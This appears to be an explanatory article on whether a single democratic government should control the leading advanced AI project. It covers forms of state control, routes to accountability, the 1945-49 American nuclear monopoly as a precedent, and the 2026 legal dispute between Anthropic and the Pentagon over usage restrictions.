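# A single democratic government controlling the leading advanced AI project

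## What would it mean for one democratic government to control the leading AI project?

Private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the leading companies are American, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Their executives decide what to train, whom to sell it to and when to release it. As the systems have become more capable, more people in politics and research have asked whether these decisions should stay in private hands. Some argue that if one actor is to lead, a democratic government is the safest candidate, because voters, legislatures, courts and the press can hold it to account. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what control would involve and which part of the government would exercise it.

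Advanced AI is a loose term for general-purpose systems that do a wide range of intellectual work at or near the level of skilled people, and for the stronger successors their developers expect to build. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also vary, though the term sounds stricter. One comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security side of economic relations with China. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and, in the same sentence, as systems that would outperform the sharpest human minds at everything. These standards are very different, because a machine could match a competent professional in every field and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematicians.

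The AI systems of late 2026 do work that only specialists could do a few years ago. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they find security flaws in software and have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. Anthropic thought its Mythos model was so good at finding such flaws that it withheld the model from the public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. According to press reports cited in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the National Security Agency was using Mythos by June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

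AI also helps to build AI. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to AI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic had invited METR in and given it access to internal data and staff, so the estimate rests on what one company chose to show. If AI's contribution keeps growing, it could lead to a fast takeoff, a period of weeks to months in which AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it, usually because AI speeds up AI research. Nobody knows whether that will happen. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they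 might not.

The leading AI project is the organisation with the most capable AI systems. In November 2026 it was not obvious which organisation that was. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi reported that the two tied on one composite index of capability and that Fable led by three points on another. According to WPXI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American developers are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

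Monopoly control means that one body decides how the leading project trains, uses and shares its systems, and that no rival has comparable ones. If the US government took over Anthropic, it would still not have a monopoly, because OpenAI would have a model about as good. It would also have to bring the other American developers under the same authority or hold them back, and stay ahead of China. A fast takeoff could help by turning a lead of a few months into a gap that nobody else could close.

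### From a licence to a state laboratory

A government can control a company without owning it. The Cairo Review suggests that the word "nationalization" hides more precise questions about who has custody of the systems, who can authorize their release, who has access to them, and who has the final say in a dispute. Much of this becomes clear from who decides what to train, what to use a system for, and when to release it to others. Six forms of control, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, divide those decisions differently.

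| Form of control | Who decides on training | Who decides on use | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and testing | The company, unless the government refuses permission | The company, within the terms of the licence | The company, unless the model fails a test |
| Early access | The company | The company, though officials can try the model first | The company, after officials have seen the model |
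| Contracts and compulsion | The company, with government orders at the front of the queue | The government for what it buys, within the contract; the company for the rest | The company, unless a contract or a legal order limits it |
| Part ownership | The company's board, where the government may have votes | The board and its managers | The board, subject to any government veto |
| Full ownership | Managers who answer to the government | Managers, or the government if it chooses to instruct them | The government, if it chooses to use its power as owner |
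| Project merged into the state | Officials | Officials | Officials, who may keep the system secret |

The ranking is rough. An agency that can refuse a licence for a training run has more power than an official who has only a company's promise of an early look.

Licensing and testing leaves the company in charge of the project but lets the government block its models, much as regulators can block medicines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for an American law of this kind. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests by government agencies or outside bodies licensed by them, and give evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. The Business Times reports that he also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their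 newest models to train the next ones. For now, companies decide for themselves when to pause. Anthropic chose to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A licensing power would let the government stop a model, but not make a company build one or build it for a public purpose.

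Early access lets the government learn what is coming but gives it no formal power to decide anything. Under a voluntary scheme that the White House set up in June 2026, companies may let federal agencies examine a model for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review describes the result as "state access without formal state control". In practice, access may give the government some control, because an official who has seen a model early can ask for a delay, and a company that hopes for government contracts or data centre permits may not feel free to refuse.

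Contracts give the government a say over what it buys, but the two sides can disagree about how far that say extends. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether the company could prohibit the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, goes further than contracts by allowing the government to make companies accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. The Biden administration also used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to share the results of their safety tests. Neither tool puts officials in charge of running a laboratory, but a government that is the largest customer and has priority over others can still shift a company's research a long way towards its own needs.

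Soft nationalization is growing government control over private AI companies without government ownership. In this account, control builds up through a series of separate measures rather than a single decision. The government responds to one security scare by requiring reports on large training runs, and to the next by requiring security clearances for researchers or placing officials inside the laboratory, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Later it may want to approve customers or ration chips. No single step looks like a takeover, but eventually officials may make most of the important decisions while shareholders still own the companies. Milder forms of soft nationalization are hard to distinguish from the ordinary regulation that most industries face. Usage of the term also varies. The think tank R Street applies "soft" nationalization to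 equity stakes and profit-sharing, and "hard" to outright ownership.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to move toward government control in stages. The government would first demand to see what the companies are doing, then attach conditions to what they may do, and then draw them into classified work and secure facilities. Seizure would become a serious option only if these steps disappointed or after a crisis. The reasoning is mostly practical. The leading developers have cloud contracts, energy deals and many business customers, and a takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution that no one could settle quickly. This is a forecast about politicians, and according to the same analysis, a sudden jump in capability could overturn it.

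Part ownership brings a government money and sometimes votes, but the size of a stake is a poor guide to the power it gives. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the federal government veto some of the company's decisions. The government's stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, for which it committed up to $8.9 billion, is far larger in money, but its size alone gives no such veto. Proposals for AI companies also vary widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. A 5% holding alone would not determine what a company trains or releases. Fortune (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that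 would levy a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund with voting rights and seats on company boards. Half the votes could well be enough to decide what a company trains. Much of the control would then belong to whoever instructs the fund's managers, which might be a minister, a legislature or an independent board.

A government with full ownership can appoint and replace the directors without running the business itself. The US government held most of General Motors after the 2009 rescue and largely left making cars to the company's managers. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership of the two companies. They object that the founders of both promised to develop AI in humanity's interest, then gave way to the market incentives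 they had warned against.

Under the fullest form of government control, the project becomes part of the state. Officials set its goals, public money pays for it, and secrecy law may cover its results, in which case they would not normally be made public. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists this first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commissioners thought most important. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but its recommendations do not bind Congress.

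The USCC's specific proposals are much less drastic than the secret state laboratory that a comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. It proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the system that puts defence orders ahead of others. These measures rely on contracts and compulsion, and the companies would still own and run their laboratories. A politician who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI may therefore not be proposing a state laboratory, so it helps to check which row of the table the proposal belongs in.

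### Which part of the government decides

Control by a democratic government would usually mean control by its executive, the branch headed by a president or prime minister. The agency that issues a licence, the defence department that signs a contract and the finance ministry that votes the government's shares all belong to the executive. Legislatures pass laws and approve spending, and courts settle disputes, but neither is designed to run a laboratory from day to day. Checks and balances would let legislatures, courts and independent officials block or correct the executive.

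Those checks do not start working automatically, and an executive can acquire a good deal of control over companies before the legislature votes. By late 2026 the Trump administration had taken equity stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Tad DeHaven, an analyst there, told CBS News that the administration had done so without congressional approval, whereas Congress had passed a law authorising the 2008 bank rescue. DeHaven dislikes state ownership in general, but his point here is about procedure and also applies to AI.

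How much the executive can do against the legislature's wishes depends on the constitution. Suppose the head of government orders a state AI project to start a training run that most legislators think is dangerous. In the United States, which has a presidential system, Congress could pass a law against it, but if the president vetoed the law, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Congress cannot dismiss a president for bad judgement, since removal requires impeachment by the House of Representatives and conviction by two-thirds of the Senate. It can refuse to fund the project, which is a serious threat if the project depends on annual budgets but a weaker one if it earns its own income by selling services.

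In Britain's parliamentary system, the House of Commons can bring down the government by a single vote, as it did in March 1979, when James Callaghan lost a vote of confidence by 311 to 310. Such defeats are rare because the prime minister normally leads the party that holds most of the seats. A British prime minister with a solid majority may ordinarily face less resistance over an AI project than an American president whose opponents control Congress.

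### Accountability and its three routes

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A laboratory could publish every test result and still not be accountable, if no reader could impose consequences. For the duty to have force, overseers must have information, judge well, be able to impose a sanction, act in time, and represent those affected. Each of these conditions can fail on its own. A committee may learn of a reckless training run only after it has finished, or hear in time but misunderstand what the engineers tell it. And an American committee that does everything right still answers to American voters, although a powerful system may also change the lives of people in other countries.

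Democracies hold their executives to account in three ways. The most familiar is elections, in which voters can remove a government or strengthen its opponents. Elections carry the heaviest ordinary sanction in politics, but they happen only at fixed intervals. Americans choose a president every four years and most of Congress every two, while WPXI quotes Amodei calling a delay of six weeks "substantial" in AI development. A voter who likes a president's tax policy but fears his AI policy also has only one vote to cover both.

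Checks by other branches are more precise. A court can strike down a single order without affecting the rest of a government's programme, and a legislative committee can summon the official who signed it. Independent officials such as inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside US government departments, can look at files that outsiders never see. All of them need legal authority over the matter and must be willing to use it against people who may belong to their own party.

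The remaining check on the executive is pressure from the press and civil society. Journalists, researchers, campaigners and professional bodies can seldom punish an executive themselves. They find things out, publicise them and make them harder to ignore, but then depend on voters, judges or legislators to act.

The American equity stakes show the routes working together, and how slowly they can work. A think tank counted the stakes and reporters publicised the count. Meanwhile, some Democrats in Congress asked for documents about investments in three mining and magnet companies. The midterm elections of November 2026 then gave the Democrats control of Congress, and DeHaven expects them to look into the stakes in 2027. That would be more than a year after the government announced its stake in Intel in August 2025. Such a delay may do little harm when the asset is shares, which a government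 can sell again, but it is more worrying when the asset is an AI system that improves from month to month.

The ways of holding a government accountable can also weaken. Democratic backsliding is a gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press or other democratic institutions, and it often happens through steps that are each legal or nearly legal. A government that was fully accountable when it took control of an AI project might be much less accountable a few years later, while still controlling the project.

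## Why might a democracy be trusted with a monopoly on advanced AI?

The argument for a democracy is that it would be more accountable than the other likely owners. If advanced AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, whoever controls the leading project will hold something close to military power. An elected government would answer to voters, legislators and courts, while a chief executive would answer to a board and shareholders, and a dictator to almost nobody. Democracies already keep their armies and nuclear weapons under elected leaders for much the same reasons, and few people would rather see them in private hands.

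### The people who make the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the argument most forcefully in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and the core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, and did not expect all the researchers to become civil servants.

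He worried mainly about who would command superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He thought that leaving it with a technology executive would be like giving that person the nuclear arsenal. He called his alternative "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions over newly designed ones. He wrote that American courts, laws and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, had restrained the government for two centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within a week.

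A single project might also find it easier to be careful, because competing companies each have reason to fear that a rival will overtake them if they pause. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner argued that democracies with a two-year lead could use some of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a dangerous moment. A two-month lead would leave no such margin. He also defended democracy on the grounds that nobody knows what the right values are, so a society needs ways to experiment and correct its errors. This may be the best reason to prefer a democracy, because it doesn't require voters or politicians to be especially wise, so long as the country can still reverse its mistakes.

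Aschenbrenner said his main claim was a forecast, not a recommendation, although he also called the government project the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such forecasts help bring about the dangerous world they describe. Officials who believe that a race with China is inevitable may well start one. This is a good objection to treating the project as inevitable, but it doesn't show whether a government would run the project better or worse than a company. By November 2026 the laboratories had not merged, though his forecast still had at least a year to run.

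Two more recent proposals also rely on democratic institutions, but without his single project. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democracies are "uniquely positioned" to oversee powerful AI because they combine innovation with public accountability, independent oversight and the ability to change course. OpenAI adds that the federal government has resources no company can copy, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. It wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to examine the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in keeping the final decision on release.

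Schneier and Sanders would take that decision away from the companies, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets. The government would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, which already manages a research portfolio of about $200 billion. The data centres would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more open than private ones, and they would give up the pursuit of AGI, which they consider fanciful and antisocial. They would also let other private laboratories continue, so their proposal is not a monopoly either.

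Aschenbrenner is therefore the only one of the three to defend something close to a monopoly, and he says the least about how to keep the project accountable. He acknowledged that "scarcely any attention" had gone into how the checks and balances would work. Because the wartime atomic project had been kept secret even from Congress, he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials, but he proposed little else. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also favours a national project, concedes that the traditional checks and balances were not designed for this. It calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked.

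### Why leaders who need votes might behave better

Political scientists have offered several explanations of why democratic leaders might use power more carefully than others, none of which depends on those leaders having better character. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed in the early 2000s, assumes that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argue that the larger the winning coalition, the more leaders concentrate on effective public policy.

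Democratic leaders have more reason to provide public goods than to bribe supporters, mostly because they need the support of so many people. The cost of bribery rises with the number of people bribed, while the cost of a public good does not rise much with the number who enjoy it. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend on staying in power. If she needs the support of 1,000 army officers and officials, she can give each of them $10 million. If she needs 50 million voters, she can give each of them only $200, and they would probably rather have clean water or a competent army.

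The size of the selectorate also affects how loyal supporters are. Suppose a dictator chooses those 1,000 supporters from a million party members. A supporter who helps a rival take power has roughly a one in a thousand chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so he will tolerate a lot of bad policy before he switches sides. In a democracy, the winning side needs about half the voters, so a voter who switches sides risks little, and an incumbent has to perform well to keep her support.

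Applied to AI, the theory gives some grounds for optimism. Protection against an AI system that escapes human control is a public good, since a president cannot protect only his own voters from it. A system that spies on the opposition is closer to a private good for the ruling party. A leader with a large coalition should prefer providing the protection to providing the spying system. But the theory gives the leader no reason to provide anything for people outside the selectorate, and its prediction holds only while the leader needs the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add that leaders facing the threat of revolution may either restrict freedoms such as assembly and information or offer more public goods. Their choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A government can collect oil income, for example,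 without much help from its citizens. A state AI project that earned enormous profits with few workers could similarly make the government less dependent on its citizens.

Another reason is that a democracy's promises may be easier to believe. A government with a monopoly would probably promise not to use its systems against its own citizens, or to share the benefits with other countries, and it would matter whether anyone could believe it. In a 1994 article, the political scientist James Fearon modelled an international crisis in which two states can each attack, back down or escalate further at any moment. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down is punished at home, which Fearon called an audience cost, and this cost grows as the crisis continues. Eventually one side would rather fight than retreat. Fearon concluded that leaders who face higher audience costs can signal their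 intentions more believably, and he thought that these were mostly leaders of democracies.

Later tests gave this idea mixed support. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. Studies of real crises have supported the idea less. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to commit them, and that voters care more about whether a policy turns out well than about whether it matches what the leader said. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the data behind the claim that democracies make more effective threats, and found no sign that they do. A president might lose very little support by breaking a vague promise about AI, and if the project is secret, voters may not find out.

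Institutions could make a democracy's promises harder to break. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry asked what states do when winning a major war leaves them far stronger than everyone else. They can dominate the others, leave them alone, or build institutions that limit their own freedom of action. A state that builds such institutions gives up some power in exchange for an order that others accept and that may outlast its own strength. Ikenberry thought democracies were better placed to do this because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby their politicians, and because they cannot easily reverse a treaty. His main example was the American-led order after 1945, with its economic institutions and its alliance with western Europe.

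A government with the leading AI project could try to follow this example, and Aschenbrenner hoped for a coalition of democracies that would provide some of the checks. But the bargain appeals most to a state that expects its advantage to fade, and a government that thinks a fast takeoff will put it permanently ahead has less reason to seek the goodwill of weaker countries.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

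The closest historical case of a democracy with sole control of a decisive new technology is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States used two bombs on Japanese cities at the start of that period and has never used another in war. The record looks encouraging at first. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, and it offered to place atomic energy under international control.

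Some prominent people did want to attack. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay all favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted international control.

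The idea also reached the president through official channels. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll advised that the country should be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed this advice in the board's report before sending it to President Harry Truman. They accepted that such a change of policy was for Truman to decide, and he never made the change. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Civilian control worked much as its defenders say it should. But shortly before Anderson spoke, Francis Matthews, the civilian secretary of the navy, had publicly suggested "instituting a war to compel cooperation for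 peace".

It is harder to say how much of the restraint came from democracy, but public opinion probably contributed. Zaidi and Dafoe list war-weariness and a belief that striking first was un-American among the reasons no attack took place, and they note that politicians responded to the public's wish to bring the troops home. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, 60% of Americans still told Gallup that their country should not use the bomb in Korea. But support for a preventive war against the Soviet Union began to grow noticeably that year.

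Elections seem to have contributed less. Wilson Center's *The 1948 Election* finds a split between the Truman administration's aims for atomic weapons and the public's concerns before the vote, which makes it hard to argue that Truman held back to avoid being voted out. His memoirs don't help much either. He wrote in them that war prevents nothing except peace, but Gentile warns that Truman was reading the later idea of deterrence back into years when his planners were thinking about how to win.

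The United States also had very few bombs. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196, including reserves, but at the end of that year there were about seven, and none of the bases from which the bombers were to fly had the pits needed to load them. A strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. Many officials also saw no urgency because they expected the monopoly to last, and one war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. Truman's confidence owed a lot to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who knew most of the secrets and badly underestimated the Soviet programme. A dictator with the same arsenal and advisers might well have waited too.

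The American offer to put atomic energy under international control is a better test of whether a powerful democracy will bind itself. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic work. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a staged process. Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls the Baruch Plan the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Once the new authority existed, no country would build more bombs and the existing ones would be destroyed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

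The offer seemed extraordinary coming from the only nuclear power, but Baruch had changed the earlier proposal in ways that made it less attractive to Moscow. Members of the Security Council would lose their veto over atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not block a punishment. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what the Soviets had and then abandon the process before giving up much. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a plan that favored his own side just as much. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

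The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council then stopped it. Carnegie Endowment (2005) blames both sides. Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, and neither Truman nor Baruch would compromise at a time when more and more American officials thought the country could and should keep its nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. They also conclude that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have produced an agreement.

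Democratic politics pushed the United States both toward and away from international control of atomic weapons. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to international control before his secretary of state had tried to get anything in return from Moscow. But he chose Baruch, who knew little about atomic matters, to negotiate it, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Voters were inconsistent too. In September 1945, about 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Such a public can push a government to make an offer, but on terms the other side will refuse.

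Britain's experience is worse for Ikenberry's argument, even though Britain was an ally. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner recommends as a model for AI, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that ended almost all of this sharing. Few members knew of the agreement. By early 1948 Britain had also given up its right of consent. A democratic legislature thus undid a promise of self-restraint through an ordinary law, partly because the executive had hidden the promise from it.

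This is one case, and it is less reassuring for AI because AI differs from atomic bombs. Building bombs took scarce materials and years of work. A developer can copy a trained AI system quickly, although running many copies still takes a lot of chips and electricity. An AI monopolist could also use its advantage less visibly, for example by breaking into foreign networks. Such attacks might never provoke the public revulsion that an atomic war would have, and the government might not need to admit to them.

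### Five conditions for accountability to work

The case for trusting a democracy assumes that its institutions will still work after the government has advanced AI. Aschenbrenner relies in one chapter on generals to refuse illegal orders, but warns in another that a dictator with a robotic army would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings. An elected leader's robots might be just as obedient. Fisher warns in *Liberty by Design* that if Americans automate their military and executive branch without also strengthening the checks on them, they may never be free again.

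Even if the institutions survive, they restrain a leader only under certain conditions. Suppose a president could release an AI system that is good for her and dangerous for everyone else. Fear of punishment will deter her only if the expected penalty outweighs her gain. The chance of punishment depends on information, judgement, sanction and timing. Each helps only if the others are in place, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked, she faces only about a 41% chance of punishment. To deter her, the penalty would then have to be almost two and a half times her gain. If any of the four has no chance of working, no penalty is large enough. Scope, the remaining condition, determines whose losses the overseers would punish her for.

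Each explanation of democratic restraint assumes that some of the five conditions hold. Audience costs arise only if the audience can see that a leader has broken a promise. Selectorate theory assumes that voters can tell good policy from bad and can still remove the leader. Ikenberry's institutions can widen the scope by giving other countries a say, but only if they act fast enough to matter. Poor judgement is perhaps the most troublesome failure, because it can cause accountability to reduce safety. Voters who mistake a careful delay for cowardice may punish the president for it.

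Suppose a government owns the leading AI project, and its newest system can defend the national electricity grid against hackers. In simulated attacks, the system works well 19 times out of 20, but the other time it cuts off power to a whole region for a week to get rid of the intruder. The engineers want six more months to fix this. The president faces an election in three weeks and wants to switch the system on now. If accountability works, a legislative committee sees the problem in the test results and threatens to stop the project's funding, so the president waits.

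Any of these conditions could fail. If the test results are secret and the committee hears only that the system has repelled 19 attacks, it has no reason to object. Even if it sees the full results, it may misjudge them. A 5% risk of a regional blackout per attack sounds small, but with one serious attack a month, the chance of at least one blackout within a year is about 46%. A committee that mistakes the risk per attack for the risk over a year could approve the system in good faith.

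Alternatively, the committee understands the danger but has no effective way to stop the launch, because the project earns its own income and the president can veto a law against it. Or the committee has the power to stop her, but the hearing is a month away and she switches the system on this Monday. By the time the members meet, the electricity companies have dismantled their old controls and can't easily go back.

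Finally, suppose the committee is well informed, competent, powerful and quick. The engineers find a way to keep the lights on at home by cutting off a neighbouring country that shares the grid. The committee studies the design and approves it, because none of the people who would lose electricity, including patients in the neighbour's hospitals, can vote for its members.

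## How much control does the US government have over frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, the US government runs none of the leading AI projects. No federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time). The government's influence comes mostly from its purchases, from older laws that Congress passed for other purposes, and from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president. A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tested how far that influence reaches and how well courts can limit it.

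### Anthropic's two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of that account comes from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not contest.

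At first the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits as a danger. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI makes it possible to use information about Americans in ways that nobody had in mind when the existing laws were written. It also did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to do the weapons work safely. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

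Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it. They made more sense as a bargaining tactic, because Anthropic would lose either way.

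Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government's power to put its own orders first also lets it demand a product on terms the company has never offered anyone.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on his social media site to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

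Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs obeyed within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the restrictions lasted, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. The government's strongest leverage was therefore over Anthropic's other customers.

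This part also had the least support in law. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a statute that lets a defense secretary forbid contractors to deal with a company on unrelated matters. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that when the case reached court, Justice Department lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. The government thus narrowed the ban when it had to defend it, before the judge had ruled. Until the lawyers' statement, customers had only Hegseth's post to go by.

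### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws are heard in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and one of the two designations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she described the measures as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for speech that the constitution protects. Michael called the decision a disgrace and claimed that it contained dozens of factual errors. Her order only restored the position of 27 February, and it left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another company's model by lawful means (Lin 2026).

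The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three of its judges declined to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the dispute, and the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the fighting. They weighed this against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

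Lin made her ruling permanent on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government's lawyers had largely given up this claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company, and for this the memo relied heavily on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated Section 3252, the law it was based on, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". She rejected a broader claim that Trump's directive violated the separation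 of powers.

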